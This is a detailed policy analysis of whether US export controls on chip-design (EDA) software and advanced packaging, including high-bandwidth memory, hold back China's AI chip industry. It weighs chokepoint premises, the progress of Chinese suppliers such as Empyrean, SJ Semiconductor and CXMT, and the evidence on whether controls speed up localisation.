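The United States restricts China's access to EDA software and advanced packaging because China needs both to make advanced chips. The case for restricting either input depends on five premises: advanced chips matter to military and intelligence AI, few companies supply the input, American or allied law applies to those companies, China would need years to develop substitutes, and the benefits of that delay outweigh the harms. These premises hold much better for EDA software than for packaging.

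### What officials said they wanted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the aim of the controls in September 2022, three weeks before BIS released its main chip rule. The United States had previously followed what he called a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argued that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

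Under the old approach, BIS could allow exports of a design tool once American companies had moved on to a better one. If the aim is the largest possible lead, a tool's age alone no longer justifies exporting it, and almost any input that helps China catch up could be controlled. Almost a year before Biden's executive order on outbound investment, Sullivan also said the administration was working on how to address investments that export controls did not cover.

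In April 2023, Jake Sullivan described the policy more modestly than he had before. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023), he used the phrase "small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. He rejected Beijing's term "technology blockade" and said export controls would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance".

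These aims conflict because a government that wants the largest possible lead will keep finding more things to control, and keeping the yard small means leaving some of them alone. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that the controls have spread to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, but 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, although it listed many of them for helping Russia evade controls. Rhodium Group described the Treasury's October 2026 investment proposal as "expanding the yard and raising the fence".

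### What makes a chokepoint

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. They observed that global networks of finance, information and trade tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor the network's users or cut some of them off, if it has the institutions to do so. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

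*The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (Kleinhans, 2022) describes the ideal chokepoint for export controls as an indispensable product that very few companies make, in a market that is hard to enter. The standard example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. ASML, the only company that sells one, needed about 5,000 suppliers and most of two decades to develop it. The table applies the five premises to EDA software and packaging.

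| Premise | EDA software | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips matter to military and intelligence AI | Engineers need it for every such chip, and for ordinary ones | Essential for leading AI processors, but also common in phones and cameras |
| Few companies supply it | Three companies have about three-quarters of the market | True of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not of packaging in general |
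| US or allied law applies to them | Yes | Only in part, because China has large packaging companies |
| Substitutes take years | Yes for a complete set of advanced tools, less so for single steps | Yes for HBM, but Chinese companies already offer many other techniques |
| Delay is worth its cost | Disputed | Disputed |

### Military uses

BIS has said that China uses advanced chips and supercomputing to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making". It also mentioned autonomous military systems and human rights abuses.

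Most weapons run on older chips, so the military case for the controls is mainly about data centres, where armed forces and intelligence agencies can train AI models, analyse images or simulate weapons. Sullivan's example of successful controls therefore doesn't fit very well. He said in 2022 that export controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, but China makes such chips in large numbers, and controls on HBM or on software for the newest transistors do not affect their production.

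Chatham House (2026) argues that a policy centred on hardware is no longer adequate for AI. If developers can get better results from the same chips, withholding a given number of chips does less to hold back a Chinese laboratory. But American laboratories can use many of the same improvements on their larger stock of chips, so they may keep their relative advantage.

EDA software and packaging are further from military use than a finished AI processor. The same routing program can help design a military processor or a washing-machine controller. HBM is more closely tied to AI because it is used mainly in AI processors and supercomputers, but wafer bonding, which the Treasury's definition also covers, is common in camera sensors.

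### Suppliers and the law that applies to them

Engineers' habits and the need to work closely with foundries keep new EDA companies out of the market. Kleinhans cites the cost of research as another barrier. EDA suppliers spend more than 35% of their revenue on research, the highest share in the chip industry, so they need large sales. The three leading companies strengthened their position by buying smaller ones, and Synopsys alone has acquired more than 100 companies, business units or technologies.

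All three major EDA vendors are based or run in the United States, so BIS can restrict most advanced EDA software without waiting for another government. It could not do the same for lithography. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explained that the October 2022 controls needed support from Japan and the Netherlands because companies there make essential machines.

US authority over the suppliers of chip design software does not guarantee control over who uses it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova 2025) reports that a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military electronics company, bought American design tools through distributors in Hong Kong, even though BIS had already listed the parent company. Chinese buyers can also get the tools through shell companies, which they can set up within days.

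Packaging has no equivalent group of three companies. China's packaging industry includes JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, and many of the bonding machines come from Europe and Asia. China also already has some American packaging knowledge, which later export controls cannot take back. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that Tongfu holds a permanent, royalty-free licence to packaging technology from the American chip designer AMD. AMD granted the licence in 2016, in a deal backed by China's state semiconductor fund, and Tongfu may use the technology for any customer at its plants in China and Malaysia.

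HBM is the part of packaging that most resembles a chokepoint. One American and two Korean companies make nearly all of it, and BIS can restrict the Korean ones through the foreign direct product rule. The case for controlling HBM is therefore much stronger than for controlling packaging as a whole. For packaging machines, the United States depends on its allies. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that Washington has to rally its partners to keep critical chipmaking machines from China.

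### How long China needs

Kleinhans predicted in 2022 that no Chinese company would offer a complete set of tools for the most advanced chips before 2030, although Chinese tools for particular steps were very likely to appear sooner. One reason was that the October 2022 controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at older processes. A Chinese EDA company that wanted to support chips below 14 nm would therefore have to work with TSMC or Samsung, and the United States could forbid that.

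SMIC has since made 7 nm chips in volume and moved on to a denser process, so Chinese developers can now work with a domestic foundry well below 14 nm. This weakens one reason for the forecast but not the others. China also spends far less on EDA research, about $270 million of the roughly $4.6 billion spent worldwide each year, according to Reinsch and Junusova.

Packaging substitutes are easier to find. Chinese companies already offer 2.5D assembly and can buy many of the necessary machines abroad. HBM takes longer to replace because a manufacturer needs suitable memory dies as well as reliable stacking. Controlling packaging in general therefore delays Chinese companies only slightly, but controlling HBM and the machines that make it may delay them by several years.

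### Why Washington restricts them together

CSIS's *Seismic Shift* draws on an analysis by CSIS researcher Gregory Allen, who identified four objectives in the October 2022 controls: to deny China AI chips, the software to design its own, the equipment to manufacture them, and the parts to build that equipment.

Each control blocks a way around another. If China could buy everything except Nvidia's processors, Huawei could design substitutes with American software and SMIC could make them on imported machines. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC can still use multipatterning software to print finer features with older machines. Huawei can then put several of the resulting dies in one package with imported memory.

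Packaging was not among Allen's four objectives, and for a time it remained a gap in the controls. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, called it "one way around technology transfer restrictions" and "a safe space that everyone invests in", according to Data Center Knowledge's *A New Front Is Opening Up in the US-China Conflict Over Chips*. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch warned in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that China could use packaging to "leapfrog" the United States and its allies.

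CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* argued that packages of less capable chips could match or exceed the most advanced semiconductors. Huawei's AI processors do not support a claim that strong, since the Ascend 950 has only about half the rated throughput of Nvidia's 2022 H100. But packaging still makes up for part of what China loses through the lithography controls, and that is a reason to restrict it.

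This reasoning has no obvious limit, because almost every material or machine in a chip factory helps to replace another. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the current controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's controls grew in scope over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. CoCom may nevertheless have delayed Soviet industry and raised its costs. Defection is a bigger problem for controls on packaging, where suppliers in several allied countries would lose sales, than for controls on EDA software.

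### What a delay is worth

*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), a CSIS report published in September, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Kleinhans made a similar argument about EDA software in 2022, proposing that governments restrict the most advanced tools and fund free, open-source ones for older chips. These free tools would help start-ups, universities and the military design chips, and in Kleinhans's view they would not threaten American companies' lead in advanced design.

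The value of the delay also depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a dispute over AI that builds its own successors. Even a short delay could matter a great deal if the first country to develop such AI gains a decisive lead, but China has more time to recover if the effects build up gradually. Rhodium names the AI company Anthropic as a leading supporter of tighter controls because of the potential for a decisive lead, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as an opponent who argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance.

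Rhodium estimated how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the first, the US government makes deals with the Chinese government and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power. In the second, the US government enforces strict controls on chips and remote access.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
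|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The estimates do not isolate EDA software or packaging, but they show that under strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 depends mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. Controls on design tools and HBM are meant to keep that number low. If these controls fail, much of the benefit of strict controls on finished chips disappears by 2030.

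### Lost sales and research

American companies fund research from their sales, so critics argue that losing Chinese customers will eventually weaken American technology. The EDA companies Synopsys and Cadence together had about $1.55 billion a year in sales in China before the 2025 cut-off. If they spend 35% of their revenue on research, those sales pay for roughly $540 million of it, twice what Chinese companies spend on EDA research.

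If electronic design automation (EDA) companies lost the whole Chinese market, they might cut research in proportion. The existing controls still allow most EDA sales, so the loss is much smaller. The objection that controls reduce research is therefore strong against a complete ban and fairly weak against narrow controls. Kleinhans thought in 2022 that restricting software for gate-all-around chips would probably be enough to hold back Chinese chip design.

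Research on other controls confirms that suppliers lose money. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate on export controls, cites a 2024 study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues that found lower revenue and profit at affected American suppliers. Slow licensing adds to the losses. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56% reported average review times of more than 180 days, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays.

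Some of the best-known reports making this objection had industry funding. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which both sell chipmaking equipment, supported the CSIS reports on packaging and EDA software. A trade group for design-software companies also supported the EDA report. These sponsors would benefit from looser controls, though that does not make the reports wrong. The EDA report concludes that shortages of skilled workers and poor enforcement threaten American economic security more than the loss of Chinese customers does.

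Allen has replied that critics assume Chinese strategy depends "solely or primarily upon U.S. actions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024). He compared chip exports to selling China nuclear submarines, which would bring American companies large short-term profits. Few people would expect those sales to stop China from developing its own submarines. The comparison supports his argument about the Chinese government's plans, but it does not answer the point about research money.

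### Pushing customers to Chinese suppliers

A related objection is that controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* says that American officials in the early 2000s talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in processors, and that one result was that China worked harder to build a chip industry. Fuller (2021) argued in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* that wider sanctions would make Chinese and foreign companies more willing to help China replace American products.

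Supporters of the controls answer that China wanted to replace these inputs anyway. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) notes that President Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance came before the American chip controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that the equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. It also says that China progressed most in types of equipment that were not controlled.

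China's slower progress in the controlled technologies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States tends to control the technologies that are hardest to copy. China would probably have progressed more slowly in those even without controls. The evidence on state support is better, but it shows what the government wanted rather than what customers wanted. A Chinese design house had little reason to risk a failed chip on unproven local software while it could count on Synopsys, but the 2025 cut-off gave it one. Beijing also responded by moving funding to local EDA companies, according to CSIS, and the urgency continued after BIS withdrew the restriction.

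When controls lead customers to switch to Chinese suppliers, Chinese EDA companies gain more than Chinese packaging companies do. An EDA company improves its software by working with customers and foundries on real chips, so each customer that switches makes the next one easier to win. Chinese packaging companies already had customers and experience before the controls.

### Money that China already has

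China's state semiconductor fund raised more than $47 billion for its third phase in 2024, so a ban on American investment cannot deprive the industry of capital. The Treasury's case therefore rests on the contacts and expertise that come with the money. It is weaker for a large packaging company such as JCET than for a young EDA company, because JCET already has experienced managers and customers around the world. The Treasury could have based the ban on how much help a company needs, but investors would have found that test very hard to apply.

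### Civilian companies

Controls on general-purpose tools also affect companies with no military business. In 2022 Kleinhans noted that some American politicians wanted BIS to require a licence for all EDA sales to China, including software for car parts and medical devices. BIS briefly imposed this requirement in 2025. The consultancy Trivium China judged in *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) that the ban would have been disproportionately disruptive if it had lasted.

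BIS defends the controls by citing China's Military-Civil Fusion policy, which is a reason to check customers carefully but not to treat every chip alike. A control based on chip type, such as the one on software for designing gate-all-around chips, leaves most civilian design unrestricted. For packaging, BIS's numerical limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and via-etching machines are better at avoiding restrictions on civilian work than the Treasury's broad definition of advanced packaging.

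### Controls as bargaining chips

When the United States withdrew the EDA restriction in 2025 in return for rare earths, it used a security control as a trade concession. CSIS argues that this damages the whole system. If Washington gives up a control it had described as essential, other governments have reason to doubt its purpose. Allies may also fear adopting a control and losing sales, only to see the United States drop its own in a trade deal.

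The United States can restrict EDA software alone, so losing allies' trust does less immediate harm there. The main drawback is that Chinese customers prepare for the next cut-off. Packaging controls are more vulnerable to that loss of trust, because any useful control on bonding machines would require the Netherlands, Austria, Singapore and others to give up sales.

A defender of the 2025 restriction could argue that it helped restart rare-earth exports, and that leverage is worthless if nobody is willing to use it. But each threat weakens this kind of leverage by giving the customer another reason to find a different supplier. Washington has also become less willing to give up controls in negotiations. Rhodium Group saw the October 2026 investment proposal as a sign that competition with China would firmly limit President Trump's deal-making, and BIS tightened its chip rules the following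 month.

China can also restrict inputs that other countries need. It dominates the processing of rare earths, and in January 2026 it imposed export controls on Japan. CSIS reports that, based on public data, China's rare-earth shipments to Japan appear to have fallen by 78% in the first two months. The United States now has to allow for a similar response if it decides to cut off EDA software.

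## What China has built in response

Chinese companies now sell software for most steps of chip design, and at least one of them makes 2.5D packages in volume. They have made less progress with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its scarcity limits how many AI processors Huawei can build. Much of this work began before the American controls on design software and packaging, so the controls explain only part of it.

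### Which design steps Chinese tools cover

Beijing-based Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, sells complete sets of tools for display panels and for analogue chips, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or battery voltage. In August 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that Empyrean had launched China's first complete set for memory chips. These markets suit a newcomer because engineers draw much of an analogue circuit by hand and a memory chip mostly repeats one cell, so neither depends heavily on the programs that place and connect billions of gates in a processor.

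Empyrean also sells tools for many, but not all, steps of processor design. It planned to widen its coverage in 2026, according to Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Most other Chinese vendors specialise.

| Company | Main products | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Empyrean | Complete sets for analogue chips, display panels and memory | Some steps of processor design |
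| Primarius | Transistor models and circuit simulation | Layout of large digital chips |
| UniVista | Digital simulation, emulators and ready-made circuit blocks | Physical design tools are new |
| Semitronix | Test machines and software that help factories raise yield | Most of the main design programs |
| Xpeedic | Signal and electromagnetic analysis, including for packages | Most of the main design programs |

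A buyer could combine these products but would then have to move the design between programs from different companies. Each transfer can introduce errors, which is one reason customers like to buy a whole set from Synopsys or Cadence.

It is harder to say which process nodes the Chinese tools support. Empyrean's design kits cover more than 70% of the nodes at Chinese foundries, according to CFi.CN's *华大九天AI+3DIC双轮驱动 国产EDA龙头加速突围* (2026), which summarises stockbrokers' research. But a 180 nm process counts the same as a 7 nm one in that figure, and most Chinese processes are old. In early 2023 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Huawei and its Chinese partners had largely replaced foreign tools for chips at 14 nm and above.

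At an industry conference on 1 September 2026, Huawei's semiconductor business published a list of the Chinese tools it said it had used for its first LogicFolding chip, with at least one for every stage from planning to sign-off. Ziniu News' *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026) reports that UniVista's simulator and debugger were on the list. Diao Yanqiu of Huawei said the Chinese verification tools already had better simulation speed and capacity than foreign ones.

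If the list is accurate, Chinese software can take a complex processor through sign-off on SMIC's densest processes. That is well ahead of Kleinhans's 2022 forecast that no Chinese company would offer a full set of design software for the most advanced chips before 2030. However, Huawei assembled its set from several suppliers, and SMIC's best process is still behind TSMC's. The list doesn't rule out that Huawei's engineers used old American programs alongside the Chinese ones.

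Other Chinese design houses probably cannot buy everything Huawei used. At the same conference, UniVista launched what it called China's first physical design tool for 3D chips. Huawei had already designed its own 3D chips by then, so it presumably used in-house software for that step. Brokers disagree about Empyrean's progress on tools for 3D chips. One summary says it has supplied them to leading Chinese customers, and another says it has started developing them.

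Unlike smaller companies, Huawei also has a manufacturer, SMIC, with a strong reason to help it test Chinese tools, because neither firm can count on American ones. A design house that uses TSMC, by contrast, still needs tools that TSMC has certified.

### Sales after the 2025 cut-off

Shares in the listed Chinese EDA companies rose sharply when news of the American licence requirement broke in May 2025. Their sales did not. Empyrean's accounts give the longest record:

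| Period | Empyrean's revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 579 | 40% |
| 2022 | 798 | 38% |
| 2023 | 1,010 | 27% |
| 2024 | 1,222 | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | 502 | 13% |
| Second half of 2025 | 823 | 6% |
| First half of 2026 | 566 | 13% |

In the six months after the restriction ended, Empyrean grew more slowly than in any other period in the table. This doesn't prove that customers ignored the cut-off. Many had American licences with a year or two left, and a company that decided in June 2025 to switch would probably have tested the new tools on a small project first. Any large effect on revenue might not appear until 2027.

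In the first half of 2026, Empyrean's software sales rose by only 4.9%, while its revenue from technical services rose by 54% to 103 million yuan, according to CFi.CN's *华大九天Q2扭亏为盈 韬律+AI产品放量在即* (2026). Services produced more than half of the company's growth. The brokers think this work ties Empyrean more closely to Chinese foundries and will help it sell software later. That is plausible, but software sales have not yet picked up.

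Customers' advance payments, another early sign, rose 22% in six months to 54 million yuan, according to CFi.CN's *华大九天2季度扭亏 AI+EDA加速落地驱动盈利拐点* (2026). That is only about 4% of a year's revenue.

Of the other two listed companies, Primarius grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 and made a small loss, while Semitronix grew by 39% and more than doubled its profit, according to Securities Times' *华大九天上半年营收同比增长12.95% 市场份额居本土EDA企业首位*. Semitronix sells mainly to chip factories, so its growth probably comes more from China's factory building than from design houses giving up Synopsys.

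All of these companies are small. Empyrean's 2025 revenue was about $185 million, roughly an eighth of what Synopsys and Cadence together had been earning in China before the cut-off. In the first quarter of 2026 it took in about $37 million, less than 1% of the industry's worldwide revenue of $5.75 billion. That total, from SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026), includes circuit blocks and services. Reinsch and Junusova describe American companies as still dominant in design tools but slowly losing market share.

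Empyrean spent 411 million yuan on research in the first half of 2026, or 73% of its revenue, as it tried to catch up, and it lost 45 million yuan. Its research staff of 1,128 is much smaller than Synopsys's or Cadence's. The company can sustain this spending only while shareholders and the state are willing to fund it.

### Empyrean on the Entity List

BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. Customers can still buy from Empyrean under the listing, but a chip company that uses its tools has to share process data with it to get proper support, and the company needs a licence to share any data that is subject to US export rules.

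In February 2025 the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that SK Hynix was reviewing its use of Chinese EDA software because of possible American restrictions. If Empyrean lost a customer like SK Hynix, it would lose both revenue and feedback from engineers who know what software for leading-edge memory has to do. However, Quartr's summary of Empyrean's results for the first half of 2025 mentions strong growth overseas.

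The listing brought Empyrean closer to the state. Within two weeks, DIGITIMES reported that a state-owned enterprise was backing the company, and China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group that already held a large stake, became its controlling owner. In March 2025 Empyrean announced that it would buy Xpeedic, which would have given it a strong set of packaging tools. The two companies couldn't agree on terms and dropped the deal that July, a week after the American restriction ended.

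Empyrean's revenue growth fell from 21% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, its first full year on the list. But growth had already been slowing for three years, and Primarius, which BIS did not list at the same time, has since grown no faster. The listing may have hurt Empyrean, but the size of the effect can't be determined from its revenue.

### Who packages in volume

Chinese packaging companies announce a lot of capacity, but announced capacity is a poor guide to how many working packages a plant will deliver. SJ Semiconductor has the clearest record of volume output. SMIC and JCET founded it in 2014, and BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2020. In the prospectus for its 2025 listing application, the company put its share of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue at about 85% for 2024. Multi-die packages grew from about 5% of its sales in 2022 to more than half in the first half of 2025.

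One unnamed customer provided almost three-quarters of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in 2024, so China's 2.5D industry consisted largely of one supplier working for one buyer. This arrangement can support a large AI chip programme, but a fault at a single company could stop much of the country's output.

The three biggest Chinese packagers are much larger than SJ Semiconductor but mostly do other work. JCET said in January 2023 that it had begun volume production of multi-die packages for foreign customers, including some with 4 nm dies. Tongfu depends on AMD for about half of its revenue and assembles many of AMD's processors, though TSMC does the most difficult packaging for AMD's AI chips. Huatian set up a company in Nanjing in August 2025, with capital of 2 billion yuan, for 2.5D and 3D packaging. This is still a plan, and customers usually take a year or more to approve a new line.

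Many smaller companies are following. Li (2026) reports in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, published by DIGITIMES, that the effort now includes specialist packagers and chiplet start-ups and is increasingly aimed at AI and high-performance computing. Some of the 20 companies will probably fail to find customers, because few Chinese chips need 2.5D assembly and Huawei already has a supplier, SJ Semiconductor. They could still serve as a reserve if Huawei's orders exceed SJ Semiconductor's capacity.

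### Packaging machines

A Chinese factory usually takes a new machine on trial, runs wafers through it for months and pays only if the results are good enough. Repeat orders are the best sign that a machine works in production. By that standard, Chinese toolmakers are at very different stages:

| Machine | Maker | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for through-silicon vias | AMEC, Naura | In commercial use |
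| Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding | Piotech | Repeat orders |
| Hybrid bonding | Naura | Customer trials |
| Plasma dicing | AMEC | Customer trials |

Plasma dicing cuts a wafer into dies with a reactive gas instead of a saw. It leaves fewer particles, which matters for hybrid bonding because a speck of dust can hold two surfaces apart and ruin thousands of connections. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), which summarizes ETNews reporting, says Naura, AMEC and the polishing-machine maker Hwatsing are adapting tools they already make for wafer fabrication. It says much of the new equipment is in early validation.

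AMEC has sold machines for etching vias to Chinese packagers for more than a decade, so the American licence requirement covers a step for which China has its own supplier. AMEC's machines may not match the best American ones on the deep, narrow vias in HBM. Chinese bonding machines are newer, but BIS left bonders off its list, so Chinese factories can keep importing them while Naura's customers test the bonders Naura makes.

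*The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, compares the dates of American controls with monthly trade figures. American chip exports fell after the controls, while the EU, Japan and Singapore exported significantly more chipmaking equipment. The study looks at short-term effects on equipment in general, and stockpiling before allied countries imposed their own controls could account for some of the increase.

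The Chinese memory maker YMTC has used wafer bonding in flash memory for years, and Korean media reported in early 2025 that Samsung had licensed some of YMTC's bonding patents. Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro shows how much the technique has advanced, but neither product proves that the bonding machines were made in China.

### What limits Huawei's AI processors

Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors contains two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM. Packaging them together let Huawei sell a processor with twice the silicon of its predecessor without designing a new die, and put enough memory close to the compute dies to keep them supplied with data. It also introduced a new source of failures.

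Estimates from 2025 show which part ran short first. The CSIS account of TSMC's two million dies said that they were enough for a million 910Cs, but that only about 75% of the processors were surviving packaging. That leaves 750,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted them:

13 million stacks ÷ 8 per processor ≈ 1.6 million processors

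On these figures, Huawei had more memory than its dies could use, so the supply of dies limited production first. But SMIC can make more dies, and nobody in China could replace the memory at the same rate. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 processors. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 4.8 million stacks. More than half of those stacks would have to come from the stockpile or smuggling.

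Packaging failures make the memory shortage worse. If 250,000 processors fail in packaging and none of their memory can be saved, they waste 2 million stacks, as many as CXMT was expected to make in a year. Even if Chinese packagers have enough machines, their yield still affects how many processors Huawei can sell. Raising it from 75% to 90% would give Huawei a fifth more processors from the same memory.

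Huawei has since adapted its products to the available supply. In September 2025 it announced its own brands of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the Ascend 950 series, without saying who would make the dies. The cheaper version, the 950PR, probably does not use true HBM.

Huawei also makes up for weak processors by linking many separate packages. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C processors with optical cables. SemiAnalysis calculated that the system had about 1.7 times the rated 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's 72-processor rack of the time, but used more than five times as many processors and almost four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power stations, so it may be able to tolerate the extra electricity use. The extra processors are a bigger problem because each one needs memory.

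### Chinese HBM

CXMT, based in Hefei, is China's largest maker of working memory and the country's best hope for producing HBM. Reuters reported in May 2024 that CXMT had developed sample HBM stacks with Tongfu, and by late 2025 it had reportedly sent HBM3 samples to customers including Huawei. SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3 in 2022 and has since moved on two generations. If CXMT reached volume production of HBM3 in 2026, it would be about four years behind SK Hynix.

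A sample shows that the design works, but volume production also needs high yields, which SK Hynix and Samsung have spent a decade improving. CXMT also has to split its wafers between HBM and ordinary memory, which is easier to make and has many more buyers. The state can push CXMT to favour HBM, but that would cost the company money.

YMTC could become a second source of HBM. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the company was looking at making working memory (DRAM), including HBM. Its experience with wafer bonding would help, since bonding without solder makes a stack thinner and lets heat out more easily. But YMTC had sold only flash memory, and it would have to learn to make the DRAM dies as well as stack them.

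The American controls have probably affected HBM more than any other part of packaging. China had no HBM industry when the ban took effect, and Huawei has had to ration its stockpile and redesign a product. CXMT's progress suggests the effect will shrink over the next few years, though perhaps too slowly for Huawei's plans.

### Did the controls cause this progress?

China has tried to replace foreign design software before. In the late 1980s, when Western export restrictions kept the country from buying EDA tools, the government organised engineers to write a Chinese system called Panda. They finished it in 1993. By then the restrictions were easing, American companies entered the market, and Chinese customers preferred their products. Domestic development languished for more than a decade. Some of the Panda engineers later helped build Empyrean.

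The episode suggests that access to good foreign tools holds back local ones, but the recent record fits that idea less well. Empyrean grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, when Chinese companies could still buy almost any American design tool, and more slowly as the controls tightened. Its customers in those years may have been reacting to Huawei's listing in 2019, government subsidies, or better products. Huawei's own tools are stronger evidence that losing foreign tools spurs local development, because Huawei did lose its suppliers and had to find others. But that was the effect of a ban on one company, years before BIS wrote its first rule for EDA software.

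CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds the same mix of motives among buyers of older chips. They are switching to Chinese suppliers to hedge against future controls, because the government presses them to, and because the Chinese chips have become competitive. Sales figures do not show how much each motive contributes. Two years after the October 2022 rule, CSIS had already concluded that the controls had not changed China's policy but had "no doubt accelerated" its efforts.

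Measuring such an acceleration requires comparing companies that a control affected with similar ones that it didn't. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses BIS's 2007 restrictions on exports to China for military use, the origin of the military end-use rule that BIS stretched to cover EDA sales in 2025. BIS had planned to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after public comments. The study compares Chinese companies that had been importing the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

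The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90% from their average before the rule. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The companies also raised research spending by 49% and filed 41% more patent applications. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

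These results support both sides of the argument, because the control denied Chinese companies what it was meant to deny them but also made them do more research. BIS considered military value and whether other countries sold the products when it chose the 18 categories, so the companies that imported them may have differed from the comparison companies in other ways. The study tries to correct for this weakness by matching similar companies. It also measures effort through patent applications, and a company that files one may still be far from having a routing program that a foundry will certify.

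TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* describes Morgan Stanley data, first reported by the South China Morning Post, on 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on other countries, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely connected with semiconductors.

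The data show where investors are putting their money, but they fall well short of supporting TechRadar's suggestion that China may no longer need American hardware, or of showing that any chokepoint has gone. Companies list to raise money for things they have yet to build. XPHOR, an optical chip maker, for example, applied in mid-2026 to raise 2.43 billion yuan (about $358 million), partly to expand its capacity, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026).

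The Chinese government also decides which companies may list. In June 2024 the securities regulator said it would give priority on the STAR Market to companies making breakthroughs in core technologies. Their share of listings would probably have risen after that even without a change in US policy, although the regulator may have had the US controls in mind. The figures TechRadar reports don't separate EDA or packaging from the rest of the chip industry either.

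Other evidence suggests that China still depends on foreign technology. American-run companies still had more than 70% of China's EDA market in mid-2025. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Chinese companies cannot yet build the most precise machines needed for advanced chips, even though spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025. The Ascend 910C, the product most often cited as proof that the controls had failed, relied heavily on dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

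Market share can overstate China's progress. CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, a large change from a few years ago, when Nvidia dominated the market. But their share rises whenever Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, even if Huawei's output stays the same.
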